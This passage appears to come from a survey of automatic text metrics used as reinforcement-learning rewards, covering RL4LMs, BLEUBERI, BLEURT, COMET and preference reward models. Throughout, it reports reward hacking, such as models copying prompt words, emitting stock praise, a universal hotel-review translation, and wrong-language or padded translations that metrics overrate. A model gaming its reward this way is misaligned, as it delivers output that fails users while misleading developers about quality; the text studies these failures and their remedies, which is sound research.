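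Ramamurthy and colleagues released the RL4LMs library and GRUE, a benchmark of seven text generation tasks that include summarisation, translation and dialogue. They trained a separate model on each reward. The models are very small by current standards, at 117 or 220 million parameters, but the experiments show the effect of a warm start when the reward stays the same.

The clearest case is CommonGen, a task in which the model receives a few words and must write a sensible sentence that uses them all, such as "a man is throwing a frisbee". The table gives test scores for the pretrained language model T5 after training with PPO and a KL penalty. SPICE is a caption metric that compares the objects, attributes and relations in two sentences. Coverage is the share of the given words that appear in the output.

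| Training | METEOR | ROUGE-L | BLEU-4 | CIDEr | SPICE | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.203 | 0.264 | 0.006 | 6.20 | 0.115 | 91.1% |
| METEOR reward, no warm start | 0.220 | 0.308 | 0.088 | 7.25 | 0.161 | 79.7% |
| SPICE reward, no warm start | 0.193 | 0.302 | 0.067 | 6.57 | 0.175 | 69.3% |
| CIDEr reward, no warm start | 0.211 | 0.304 | 0.074 | 6.88 | 0.143 | 80.1% |
| Warm start only | 0.321 | 0.438 | 0.329 | 16.39 | 0.299 | 94.5% |
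| Warm start, then METEOR | 0.327 | 0.450 | 0.342 | 16.80 | 0.295 | 97.7% |
| Warm start, then SPICE | 0.319 | 0.447 | 0.336 | 16.21 | 0.288 | 96.5% |
| Warm start, then CIDEr | 0.316 | 0.446 | 0.309 | 15.50 | 0.283 | 96.3% |

Without a warm start, the models learned to repeat the words in the prompt. Ramamurthy and colleagues tried to stop this by deducting 1 from the reward when an output shared n-grams with the prompt, but the models still exploited the rewards, and all scored far below the model trained only with supervision. The untrained model probably also repeated the prompt, since it covered 91% of the given words with a BLEU-4 score close to zero, as a bare list of those words would.

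After a warm start, METEOR training raised METEOR by 0.006, a small gain but larger than the variation between repeated runs, which was about 0.001. Coverage rose by three points, and CIDEr and BLEU-4 also rose. NLPO, a variant of PPO that prevents the model from sampling tokens to which it assigns very low probability, gave similar results.

METEOR's bias toward easy matches may have helped here. In storytelling the easy matches were function words, but in CommonGen they are the prompt words, which the references must also contain, so a model that learns to produce easy matches also does more of what the task requires. The KL penalty and the 20-token output limit also made the metric harder to exploit. The storytelling model had a warm start too, but its outputs were much longer and it apparently had no KL penalty.

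Training on CIDEr lowered CIDEr itself, from 16.39 to 15.50, and training on METEOR produced a higher CIDEr score than training on CIDEr did. Training on SPICE also lowered SPICE on the test set, from 0.299 to 0.288, but raised it on the development set, from 0.443 to 0.458, so the SPICE result is less certain. CIDEr training with PPO lowered CIDEr on both sets, possibly because CIDEr depends heavily on rare phrases, so a few lucky matches can dominate the training signal.

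Automatic scores were higher for reward training after a warm start than for supervised training alone, but human raters on CommonGen did not prefer it. Ramamurthy and colleagues collected human ratings for five of the seven tasks. The model that had also trained with PPO scored higher on the metrics in all five, but raters preferred the supervised model in two. The researchers suspected reward hacking that the metrics did not detect.

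### A KL penalty towards a bad starting model

The KL penalty did not prevent the copying on CommonGen. It can even preserve such behavior from the starting model, because the optimal policy multiplies each output's starting probability by $\exp(R/\beta)$, which gives a bad output that starts with a high probability a large advantage over outputs that start with a low one.

Suppose a raw model copies the prompt 99% of the time and writes a proper sentence 1% of the time, and a warm-started model has these rates reversed. Copying scores 0.25 and a proper sentence scores 0.35. At $\beta = 0.05$, the reward multiplies the odds of a sentence by $e^{2}$, or about 7.4. The warm-started model ends up writing sentences 99.9% of the time, and the raw model only 7% of the time. For the raw model to write sentences more often than it copies, $\beta$ would have to fall below 0.022, which would also make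 it easier for the model to exploit any errors in the metric.

This matches what Ramamurthy and colleagues observed on CommonGen and on ToTTo, a task in which the model describes highlighted cells in a table. A penalty for moving away from the raw model pushed the policy towards nonsense. The problem eased when they measured the distance from the supervised model instead.

### Removing the penalty from a film-review model

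GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, can continue a film review without a warm start. In the GRUE task based on IMDB reviews, it received up to 64 tokens of a review and had to add 48 more in as positive a tone as possible. The reward was the score from a classifier trained to recognise positive reviews.

Ramamurthy and colleagues set a target for the KL divergence instead of fixing $\beta$. If the policy was further from the starting model than the target, $\beta$ rose by up to 4% per update, and if the policy was closer, $\beta$ fell. They tried several targets and also trained without the penalty. The table shows averages over five runs on the validation set.

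| Training | Sentiment score | Perplexity | Word pairs used only once |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.489 | 32.2 | 47,620 |
| PPO, KL target 0.02 | 0.546 | 33.1 | 48,380 |
| PPO, KL target 0.05 | 0.594 | 33.8 | 46,336 |
| PPO, KL target 0.1 | 0.602 | 33.8 | 45,158 |
| PPO, no penalty | 0.838 | 41.9 | 31,181 |
| Warm start, then PPO, KL target 0.1 | 0.626 | 35.0 | 50,522 |
| Warm start, then PPO, no penalty | 0.796 | 42.9 | 37,040 |

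Without the KL penalty, the model wrote stock praise such as "I highly recommend this movie to all!" whatever the review was about. The sentiment score rose from 0.60 to 0.84, but perplexity rose from 33.8 to 41.9 and the text became much less varied. Starting from a supervised model did not prevent this, so the penalty is still needed.

Without the penalty, human raters' average rating for positive sentiment rose from 3.58 to 4.36, while their rating for coherence fell from 3.46 to 3.16. Human-written continuations scored 4.13 for coherence. The raters agreed with each other only weakly, but the drop in coherence was statistically significant (p = 0.035). Since the raters also found the text more positive, the classifier had measured sentiment reasonably well. The text got worse at continuing the review, which the classifier did not measure.

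Perplexity was never a reward in this experiment. RL4LMs can use it as one, but here Ramamurthy and colleagues used it only to check fluency. The check is not fully independent of the KL penalty, however, because the average penalty splits into two parts:

$$-\beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\log \pi_0(y)] + \beta\, H(\pi).$$

One part of the KL penalty rewards text to which the starting model assigns high probability, and the other, the entropy $H(\pi)$, rewards variety. GPT-2 was both the starting model and the model used to compute perplexity, so the penalty discouraged high perplexity almost directly. The coherence ratings are therefore better evidence than perplexity that the penalty helped.

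The discount factor, which shrinks the share of the final reward that training credits to early tokens, can also affect perplexity. When Ramamurthy and colleagues set it to 1, which removes the discount, PPO's perplexity reached 41.0 while sentiment rose only to 0.651. High perplexity after reward training therefore does not always mean the KL penalty was weak.

### METEOR against a reward learned from human choices

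METEOR was the most successful single reward on CommonGen, so Ramamurthy and colleagues tested it against a preference reward model. Crowdworkers compared 417 pairs of sentences for common sense and fluency, and the researchers trained an 11-billion-parameter network to predict the majority's choice. Its predictions were moderately accurate, scoring 69.5 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

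The researchers then trained one warm-started model on METEOR and another on the network's score. In a new round of comparisons, workers chose the preference-trained model's sentence 682 times (54%) and the METEOR-trained model's sentence 587 times (46%). The paper reports this difference as significant at p < 0.01. The total of 1,269 choices would fit three workers judging each of 423 pairs. If so, the choices were not all independent, and the result is a little less certain than the p-value suggests.

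The preference reward also had an advantage in this test, because workers judged the sentences on common sense and fluency, the qualities that the network had learned to predict. METEOR measures neither directly. Given that advantage, a lead of eight points is modest, and it suggests that METEOR was an adequate reward for a model that could already do the task.

### BLEU as a reward for chat models

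Modern language models are much more capable at the start of reward training than the models in these experiments were. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked whether BLEU could replace a preference reward model when training a modern model to follow instructions. They first checked how often BLEU agrees with people, using data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. Other language models wrote the references for about 900 of its prompts.

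| How the winner was chosen | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference from Qwen2.5-0.5B | 60.9% |
| Longer answer wins | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, one reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o | over 72% |
| BLEU, five references | 74.2% |
| Reward model with 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model with 27 billion parameters | 77.6% |

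The paper's introduction gives 75.6% for the larger reward model. By either figure, BLEU with five references comes within a few points of it.

Agreement rose as Chang and colleagues increased the number of references to five, but the quality of the references mattered at least as much. The set of two used references from Gemini and DeepSeek-V3, and Claude's was added only in the set of four, so the larger sets also had better references. Using five references raised agreement by only about two points over using a single one from Claude or GPT-4o.

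BLEU also agreed less with users when the reference and the answers differed more in length. Gemini's references were 4.5 times as long as the answers, and Claude's were 1.6 times as long. N-gram precision and the brevity penalty each did worse alone than together.

BLEU can do this well because a good answer to a specific instruction often shares facts and formatting with the reference. When one user asked for the world population in 2000 in both Ukrainian and English, the answer with the higher BLEU score matched the reference's figure of 6.1 billion and its labels for the two languages. Agreement was poor for mathematics and reasoning, where correct answers can look very different. Chang and colleagues also smoothed the BLEU scores, which avoids the zeros that left the storytelling model without a signal.

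The training pool held 50,000 prompts, most of them writing tasks, with references from people and from language models. GRPO training made one pass over the 5,000 prompts on which the base model had the lowest BLEU scores, sampling eight answers per prompt. Llama-3.1-8B first needed a warm start on all 50,000 examples, because it had probably seen few instructions in pretraining. The two Qwen2.5 models did worse with a warm start. A warm start therefore seems to help only when the base model lacks basic skill at following instructions.

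The next table shows average scores on four instruction-following benchmarks, judged by GPT-4.1 mini, another language model. Supervised training used the same 5,000 prompts and their references, for either one pass or the same 1,250 steps as GRPO.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on the 5,000 prompts | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
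| Supervised, 1,250 steps | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| GRPO with BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| GRPO with the 8-billion reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Developer's own instruction-tuned version | 51.2 | 39.6 | 40.1 |

As a reward, BLEU came close to the reward model on the larger Qwen model, fell further behind on the smaller one and was slightly ahead on Llama. A fast BLEU implementation scored an answer in 0.0008 seconds, while the reward model took 0.039 seconds.

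The choice of prompts had a large effect. In a smaller experiment with 1,000 prompts and Qwen2.5-7B, training on the prompts with the lowest initial BLEU scores gave an average of 45.3, while training on those with the highest gave 33.4, slightly below the untrained model. This is compatible with the rule that training can only reinforce what the model already writes, because a low average BLEU score does not mean that every sample is bad. The base model sometimes ignored an instruction, in one case answering a request for headlines with programming code and some Korean. If some of its samples follow the instruction and others don't, even a crude metric can distinguish them.

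The choice of references also mattered. The same model averaged 34.6 with references from Gemini, almost no improvement, and 42.9 with references from OpenAI's o4-mini. Across five reference models, the correlation between BLEU's agreement with human judgments and the quality of the trained model was only 0.34. That agreement was therefore a weak guide to how well BLEU would work as a reward, as it had been for METEOR in storytelling.

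### How people judged the BLEU-trained chat model

Two annotators compared 120 pairs of answers from two Qwen2.5-7B models, one trained with BLEU as the reward and the other with the reward model. One annotator judged the BLEU-trained model's answer as good or better in 67.5% of cases. The other did so in 52.5% and preferred the other model's answer in the remaining 47.5%. Both annotators were co-authors of the paper, but they had not seen any outputs before and did not know which model had written which answer. Their agreement was only fair.

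The BLEU-trained model showed no sign of the broken text that METEOR and ROUGE had produced in storytelling. In an automatic check against web search results, its claims were better supported on two of three question sets than those of the supervised model and the model trained with the reward model. On the third, it tied with the latter. The check does not measure whether the claims answer the question.

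However, the training was only one pass over 5,000 prompts, and Chang and colleagues name longer training, more data and larger models as open questions. The experiment shows that a capable model can learn from BLEU under moderate optimisation pressure, but not how much more pressure would make BLEU stop working as a reward.

### Gains that do not come from the metric

Some habits that appear during reward training have little to do with the reward. After training on BLEU, Qwen2.5-7B began 27% of its answers with "Certainly!" and Qwen2.5-3B began 52% that way, though fewer than 1% of the references contained the word. After training with the reward model, the most common opening was "Sure!" Chang and colleagues suggest that GRPO amplified slight tendencies from Qwen's pretraining, since the Llama models rarely used either phrase.

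If training can amplify a habit regardless of the reward, it might also improve a score regardless of the reward. Choshen and colleagues tested this idea by giving every token the same reward of 1. The expected update is then zero, but a typical update is not. Suppose a model gives token A a probability of 0.9 and token B a probability of 0.1. REINFORCE changes A's raw score, before conversion to a probability, in proportion to

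$$\begin{cases} +0.1 & \text{if the model samples A (90\% of the time),} \\ -0.9 & \text{if the model samples B (10\% of the time).} \end{cases}$$

These updates average to zero, since $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.1 \times 0.9$, but nine times out of ten the update makes A slightly more probable. Each exact context occurs only a few times in a translation model's training, so in most contexts the model gets only small updates towards the output that is already most probable, and never the large update that would cancel them.

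In 10,000 simulated cases, a single step with this constant reward lowered the average entropy from 2.9 to 2.85, as probability became more concentrated on the tokens that were already most likely. In the real translation system, training on BLEU lowered entropy from 3.45 to 2.82. Choshen and colleagues suspected that this sharpening was behind earlier gains. When they set all rewards to 1 in translation, BLEU improved about as much as when BLEU was the reward.

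Kiegeland and Kreutzer could not reproduce that result when they adapted translation models to new subject areas. A constant reward sharpened their models' probabilities, but with the same settings as their other runs it made the translations worse. With a learning rate ten times lower, it gained only 0.09 BLEU on average. Training the models on their own translations, with no reward, also sharpened the probabilities but barely improved the translations. Sharpening alone therefore did not produce the gains in their setting.

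A baseline removes this effect, because subtracting a baseline of 1 from a constant reward of 1 leaves zero, which produces no update. Under GRPO, identical rewards also produce no update, but random rewards do, because some outputs score above the group's average by chance. These updates should cancel over many draws, so any lasting change must come from noise or from details of the algorithm.

According to Chang and colleagues' summary of *Spurious Rewards*, a 2025 report by Shao and colleagues, random rewards improved the mathematical reasoning of Qwen2.5-Math models by bringing out strategies the models already had, but did not improve Llama or OLMo models. An improvement in one family of models is therefore weak evidence that a new metric works, unless the researchers also train the same model on a reward that carries no information, for comparison.

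Chang and colleagues ran the random-reward control for instruction following. Random rewards raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B from 34.3 to 35.3, while BLEU raised it to 44.6. For Qwen2.5-3B, random rewards lowered the score from 30.1 to 25.8, while BLEU raised it to 33.8. The BLEU scores therefore carried useful information in this experiment. But much of that information may come from the references, because 1,250 steps of ordinary supervised training on the same references gave both models higher scores than BLEU did.

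## Learned metrics: BERTScore, BLEURT and COMET

Word-overlap metrics give a good paraphrase little credit if it shares few words with the reference. Learned metrics use a neural network to compare meanings, and they agree better with human raters. In the paper that introduced BLEURT, Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020) compared metrics with human ratings of translations into English from a 2017 contest. The rank correlation, which is 1 when the metric and the raters rank the translations in the same order, was 0.32 for BLEU, 0.58 for BERTScore and 0.63 for BLEURT. As in the early tests of METEOR, the translations came from systems that had not been trained on the metric being tested.

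### How BERTScore matches tokens

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, pass the output and the reference through a pretrained language model such as BERT. The model turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that depends on the token and on the words around it. Cosine similarity measures how close two embeddings are, and equals 1 when they point in the same direction. Let $s_{ij}$ be the similarity between token $i$ of a reference with $m$ tokens and token $j$ of an output with $n$ tokens. Then

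$$R = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_{j} s_{ij}, \qquad P = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \max_{i} s_{ij}, \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

BERTScore computes recall by matching each reference token to the most similar token in the output, and precision by matching each output token to the most similar token in the reference. The matching is greedy, so several tokens can be matched to the same one.

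Take the reference "cars need fuel" and three possible outputs. The similarities in the table are invented, to show the arithmetic.

| Output | Best match for "cars" | for "need" | for "fuel" | Recall | Precision | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vehicles require petrol | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| cars need water | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| cars cars cars | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.78 |

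The paraphrase shares no words with the reference but scores 0.90, whereas BLEU would give it zero. "Cars need water" also scores 0.90, because words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar embeddings, even when swapping them makes the sentence false. The third output has perfect precision because BERTScore doesn't clip repeated words as BLEU does. In practice its precision would be somewhat lower, since the embedding of "cars" changes with the words around it.

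Zhang and colleagues offer a weighting that makes rare words count more, which reduces the reward for matching function words. Because raw scores fall in a narrow range, they also offer a rescaling that replaces $R$ with $(R - b)/(1 - b)$, where $b$ is the average score of random sentence pairs. The rescaling leaves rankings unchanged, but if $b$ were 0.8, it would multiply the optimisation pressure at a fixed $\beta$ by five.

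### How BLEURT and COMET learn from ratings

BERTScore uses a fixed formula on top of a pretrained network. BLEURT instead learns to predict the rating a person would give. BERT reads the reference and the output together and produces one summary vector $v$, from which BLEURT computes

$$\hat{y} = Wv + b.$$

Training adjusts $W$, $b$ and BERT itself to reduce the average squared difference between $\hat{y}$ and the human rating $y$. Because ratings are scarce, Sellam and colleagues first trained the network on about 6.5 million altered Wikipedia sentences, which they made by replacing or dropping words and by translating sentences into another language and back. The network learned to predict several signals for each pair of original and altered sentences, including BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore values and whether one sentence implied the other.

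COMET, which Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020) introduced in *COMET*, also uses the source sentence. A multilingual network encodes the source, the output and the reference separately, and averages the token embeddings of each into a single vector. With $s$, $h$ and $r$ for the three vectors, COMET combines them into

$$[\,h;\; r;\; h \odot s;\; h \odot r;\; |h - s|;\; |h - r|\,],$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. A small network turns this list into a score, and training again minimises the squared error against human judgments. Some COMET models learn from direct assessments, in which raters give a translation a number from 0 to 100. Others learn from MQM, a scheme in which annotators mark each error and its severity.

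Quality estimation scores a translation without a reference. COMETKiwi (Rei, Treviso and colleagues, 2022, *CometKiwi*) joins the source and the translation into one text so that the network can compare their words directly. Some versions also learn to label each translated word as correct or wrong. A larger version (Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2023, *Scaling up COMETKIWI*) improved the correlation with human judgments by up to 10 points on a scale of 100.

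Gehrmann tested the 2022 COMETKiwi on a benchmark for reward models, using pairs of translations that human raters had scored similarly. From English into Chinese, it picked the better translation 86% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4o, a far larger language model. From Chinese into English, COMETKiwi scored 59% and GPT-4o 77%. Quality estimation has a large practical advantage as a reward because a model can train on any source text without a reference translation.

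### Why a good fit to ratings is not enough

The metric's score is $M(y) = Q(y) + e(y)$, where $Q(y)$ is the true quality of text $y$ and $e(y)$ is the metric's error. Fitting the metric to human ratings keeps the average of $e(y)^2$ small over the rated translations. A text that no earlier system produced isn't among those translations, so the fit doesn't limit the metric's error on it.

Under a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the optimal policy multiplies each output's starting probability by $\exp(M/\beta)$, up to normalisation. Since the metric's score $M$ is the sum of true quality $Q$ and error $e$, this factor equals $\exp(Q/\beta)\,\exp(e/\beta)$. Overrating an output therefore raises its probability as much as an equal gain in quality would. Suppose a nonsense output has a starting probability of 1 in 100,000, and the metric overrates it by a full point, so that it scores 0.5 higher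 than ordinary outputs. In a test on outputs sampled from the starting model, this error would add 0.00001 to the average squared error, too little to notice. At $\beta = 0.05$, however, training multiplies the odds of the nonsense output by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and its probability rises to about 18%.

Sellam and colleagues warned that a metric trained on ratings from 2015 may fail to distinguish between the best systems of 2019, and they expected metrics like BERTScore, which aren't fitted to ratings, to be more robust. They had improving systems in mind, but reward training can also produce systems that are worse in ways no rater has seen.

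### Universal translations

In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) looked for such errors by training translation models with the metrics as rewards. They started with ordinary models for translating German, Chinese and Finnish to and from English, then applied minimum risk training with one metric at a time. For each source sentence, they generated 12 candidate translations with beam search, which looks for the most probable outputs.

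The table shows the English-German results. Each row gives the percentage change in the scores at the point where the metric used as the reward was highest. A fall of more than 100% means a positive score became negative. UniTE is another metric fitted to human ratings, and BARTScore uses the probability that a language model assigns to a text.

| Reward | BLEU | BERTScore | BLEURT | COMET | UniTE |
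|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| BERTScore | +0.7 | +0.7 | +0.7 | +4.6 | +4.3 |
| COMET | −15 | −3 | +2 | +13 | +11 |
| UniTE | −32 | −12 | −0.4 | +3 | +19 |
| BLEURT | −100 | −107 | +15 | −435 | −423 |
| BARTScore | −100 | −177 | −80 | −574 | −397 |

The BLEURT-trained model learned to produce a universal translation, a single output that scores well whatever the source. It was a German hotel review that praises the location and the staff twice and includes the non-word "hilfehilfsbereit", roughly "help-helpful". Two nearly identical versions of it made up 1,075 of the 3,003 test translations. BLEURT gave the review 0.87 when the reference was "123" and 0.90 when it was the single letter "a".

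Training with BARTScore produced cruder universal translations. In German-English translation, the most frequent output repeated "Mallorca!" over and over. When Yan and colleagues used only the recall part of BARTScore, the model learned universal suffixes, endings it could attach to a correct translation without lowering the score.

Hotel reviews are common in the English-German training data, so the translation model already gave them a reasonable probability. Yan and colleagues suggest BLEURT does not penalize them because its own training data came from similar text. They did not retrain BLEURT without the reviews to test this. The flaw also depended on the language. Training on BLEURT made scores on the other metrics collapse for English-German and English-Chinese. In all three directions into English, COMET and UniTE scores rose along with BLEURT scores.

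Training on BERTScore, COMET or UniTE produced no universal translations. For BERTScore, this is partly because training on it changed little. Its score peaked within 300 steps in every translation direction and rose by only 0.7% on English-German. BLEU didn't rise there, probably because Yan and colleagues had already used BLEU to choose the starting model.

Training with COMET as the reward raised the model's COMET score, with a much smaller loss on other metrics than training with BLEURT caused. But the experiment could have missed flaws in COMET for two reasons. Beam search returns the most probable translations, so a strange output that COMET would overrate might never have appeared among the 12 candidates. Yan and colleagues also judged the translations only with other automatic metrics, and they acknowledge that this method can't find a flaw that all the metrics share. COMET and UniTE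 may share flaws because they build on the same pretrained network.

### What combining two metrics repaired

The hotel review has a high BLEURT score but a very low BERTScore, so it no longer gets a high reward when the two are combined. Yan and colleagues trained English-German models on such combinations and used the entropy of each model's outputs to measure how often the model repeated itself. Entropy is highest when every test sentence gets a different translation.

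| Text | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|
| Human references | 11.55 |
| Trained on BLEURT | 6.58 |
| Trained on BLEURT and BERTScore | 11.55 |
| Trained on BLEURT and COMET | 11.55 |

The maximum entropy for 3,003 sentences is $\log_2 3003 \approx 11.55$, so both combinations removed the repetition entirely. A model that chose evenly among 96 sentences would have an entropy of 6.58.

Entropy doesn't measure whether the translations are correct, but other scores also recovered. With BLEURT and COMET as a joint reward, COMET and UniTE rose by about 14.5%, while BLEU and BERTScore stayed about the same. Adding the ordinary next-word loss to the BLEURT reward also prevented the collapse, as it had in the summarisation experiment with ROUGE-L. Combining two metrics helps only if they have different weaknesses, which is less likely when they share a pretrained network or the same human ratings.

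### Overoptimised quality estimation

A metric that doesn't use a reference has even less to constrain the output. In *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) used three quality-estimation models as rewards, two of them earlier models related to COMETKiwi. The translation model generated eight candidates for each source sentence, then trained on the candidates that the reward model scored highest. They repeated this for 10 or 20 rounds.

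When He and colleagues used one of the COMET models as the reward, they tracked four combinations of starting model and language group. In three, the reward rose while BLEURT, their main held-out metric, fell for at least part of training. They call this overoptimisation and traced it to translations that were far too long or too short and translations in the wrong language.

One Chinese source sentence introduces the rule for drinking Red Label whisky. The correct English translation scored 2.84. A version with five invented rules added, such as never drinking alone, scored 5.60. A translation into German instead of English scored 4.58.

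Such errors were rare at first and could surge late in training. Picking the best of eight candidates can spread them. Suppose 1% of samples contain an error and those samples always score highest. A set of eight then has a 7.7% chance of including at least one, so 7.7% of the new training examples have the error. If the model reproduced that rate exactly, the next round would raise it to 47% and the one after that to 99%. A real model moves only part of the way toward the new rate in each round, so the rise takes longer.

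The remedy was a simple rule that sets the reward to minus infinity if the ratio of the translation's length to the source's length is outside an accepted range, or if a language-identification program finds that the translation is in the wrong language. A candidate that fails either check therefore can't beat one that passes both. The next table shows the most severe failure, that of NLLB, a 1.3-billion-parameter translation model, on language pairs with little training data. All rows except the last show BLEURT scores.

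| Direction | Before reward training | Reward alone | Reward with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| English-Ukrainian | 70.2 | 72.5 | 71.3 |
| Ukrainian-English | 62.7 | 33.2 | 67.0 |
| Ukrainian-Czech | 61.5 | 29.7 | 70.3 |
| Czech-Ukrainian | 43.4 | 30.1 | 55.1 |
| Average BLEURT | 59.4 | 41.4 | 65.9 |
| Average COMET | 71.2 | 73.6 | 79.3 |

The rule turned an average loss of 18 points into a gain of more than 6. It also made the reward grow more slowly, and in one setting the reward fell while translation quality rose. Adding the rule changed the scores little where training had worked without it, as with the language model Llama-2-7B on the same language pairs.

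COMET scores rose slightly even in the run that failed, so anyone who checked the model with COMET alone would have missed the failure. When He and colleagues read the translations, they found many in the wrong language. They suspect that COMET fails to penalize this error for the same reason the reward does, since the two metrics are closely related.

Professional translators confirmed that the repaired reward improved translation between English and Chinese. They judged the Llama model's translations after reward training to be at least as good as those from before it in 92.5% of cases into Chinese and 87.3% into English. They did not rate the language pairs where the failures had been worst. The rule also does not address fluent hallucinations of normal length, which He and colleagues name as an unsolved problem.

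### Wrong numbers and names under COMET

In *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) found that COMET often misses errors, such as a wrong year, that leave a sentence's length, language and grammar intact. They sampled 100 translations of each sentence and used minimum Bayes risk decoding to select the one that agreed best with the others according to the metric. They repeated this with different metrics, always selecting from the same kind of pool.

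With COMET as the metric, one chosen translation had the musician Green leaving his band in 1980 instead of 1970. Another spelled the Algerian president's name "Tebboene" instead of "Tebboune". In both cases, chrF++, a metric that counts shared characters and words, picked a translation with the right number or name. Amrhein and Sennrich then checked the numbers in about 2,000 German-English and English-German translations, and removed false alarms by hand:

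| Metric used for selection | Numbers with a genuine error |
|---|---|
| BLEU | 4.4% |
| chrF++ | 4.6% |
| COMET, 2020 version | 7.2% |
| COMET, 2021 version | 16.6% |

They next altered correct translations and measured how much the 2020 version lowered the score. Changing a random noun reduced it by 0.232 on average, a person's name by 0.068 and a number by 0.037. Replacing a single digit reduced it by only 0.024 in translations into English and 0.011 in translations into German. The scores of two human translations of the same sentence differed by 0.111 on average, so a harmless choice of wording could easily affect the score more than a wrong digit. The reductions were larger when they scored against human references instead of samples, but changing a number still lowered the score far less than changing a noun.

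Retraining COMET helped only partly. Amrhein and Sennrich added about 61,000 translations with corrupted numbers or names to its 640,000 training examples and lowered their ratings. The version trained with the largest deduction lowered its scores more for several kinds of corruption than for the same changes to nouns, but still too little for a replaced digit. When this version selected translations into German, 90.2% of numbers matched the source by the researchers' automatic measure, compared with 89.1% for the original COMET and 93.4% for chrF++.

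The retrained versions' average correlation with human ratings of whole systems differed from the original's by at most 0.006. The usual test of a metric therefore can't show whether retraining has fixed this weakness. Amrhein and Sennrich suspect that the pretrained network inside COMET gives different numbers nearly the same embedding, and that this is hard to undo with later training.

### Which weaknesses remain in later metrics

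Google's *MetricX-24* shows that developers can repair some of the cruder faults. Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) concluded that learned metrics don't reliably detect missing content, duplicated text, or fluent text unrelated to the source. They added artificial examples of several faults to the training data, each with a bad score. The next table shows how often each version ranked a good translation above a damaged one, where guessing would give 50%.

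| Damage | MetricX-23 | MetricX-24 without the added data | MetricX-24 as submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent but unrelated text | 88.1% | 81.0% | 98.7% |
| Missing content | 57.8% | 68.8% | 96.3% |
| Whole translation repeated | 38.1% | 87.6% | 99.4% |
| Final punctuation missing | 66.0% | 83.7% | 82.4% |

The added data also included more human ratings, but the artificial examples account for most of the improvement on unrelated text and missing content. These faults are similar to the hotel review and the overly short translations. However, Juraska and colleagues created the test examples in the same way as the training examples, and they did not train a model against the metric to see whether it would find new faults. The test also left out wrong numbers, wrong names and output in the wrong language.

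COMET has changed more slowly. *Crosslingual Optimized Metric for Translation Assessment of Indian Languages*, a paper from September 2025, still lists a 2022 model, trained on ratings from 2017 to 2020, as COMET's flagship among those that learn from direct assessments. He and colleagues used the same model when COMET scores rose even though many translations were in the wrong language, so a metric in recent use has this weakness. The results on numbers come from the 2020 and 2021 versions, so they don't establish how the 2022 model scores a translation with a wrong digit.

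### Are semantic metrics harder to game?

Gehrmann writes that semantic metrics greatly reduced reward hacking, because models stopped producing relevant words without fluent context. This combines two claims, that the remaining errors are more fluent and that there are fewer of them.

The first claim is well supported. Training on METEOR and ROUGE produced strings of articles and pronouns, while the invented whisky rules and the wrong year are in normal English. BARTScore's "Mallorca!" is a clear exception, and the hotel review is a partial one.

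Evidence that learned metrics make better rewards than BLEU is mixed. *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* reports that BLEU often rates a machine translation well above a second human translation, while BLEURT and COMET usually prefer the human one, as professional raters do. That gives a model a better target. But in experiments by Yan and colleagues, training on BLEU did no damage, while training on BLEURT destroyed the English-German model. Amrhein and Sennrich come closest to comparing the metrics under equal optimisation pressure, and they found that COMET selected translations with more wrong numbers than BLEU did. COMET may still have avoided more errors of other kinds, which they did not count.

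Fluent errors are also harder to notice. Anyone can see that a story made of articles is broken, but only a reader who checks the source will know that Green left the band in 1970. An automatic comparison of the numbers in the source and the translation would flag that error, and a developer could add it to the reward, as He and colleagues did with their checks on length and language. The comparison would need some care, because the script that Amrhein and Sennrich used wrongly flagged about 3% of numbers, for example when a translation changed "3 pm" to "15:00".

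## Reward models trained on human preferences, and language-model judges

To train a preference reward model, developers ask annotators to choose between two outputs for the same prompt, and the model learns to score the chosen output higher. Developers use these models mainly to train chatbots and other general text generators, where a good answer can take many forms and there is often no reference answer.

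### The preference loss

The network reads a prompt $x$ and an output $y$ and returns one number, $r(x, y)$. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley-Terry model, is that people prefer output A to output B with probability $\sigma(r(x, A) - r(x, B))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$. Training therefore minimises

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big).$$

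If the network scores the chosen output 1.5 and the rejected one 0.5, the predicted probability of the actual choice is $\sigma(1) = 0.73$, and the loss is 0.31. Swapping the scores would lower the probability to 0.27 and raise the loss to 1.31. Adding 10 to both scores would change neither, because the loss depends only on their difference.

A preference reward model learns from choices between outputs and needs only the prompt and the output to give a score, whereas BLEURT and COMET learn from numerical ratings and usually need a reference. Its developers can collect comparisons on outputs of the model they are training, and collect more as that model changes. A metric trained on ratings of older systems can be wrong by any amount on new kinds of text, and collecting new comparisons reduces this problem for as long as the developers keep doing it.

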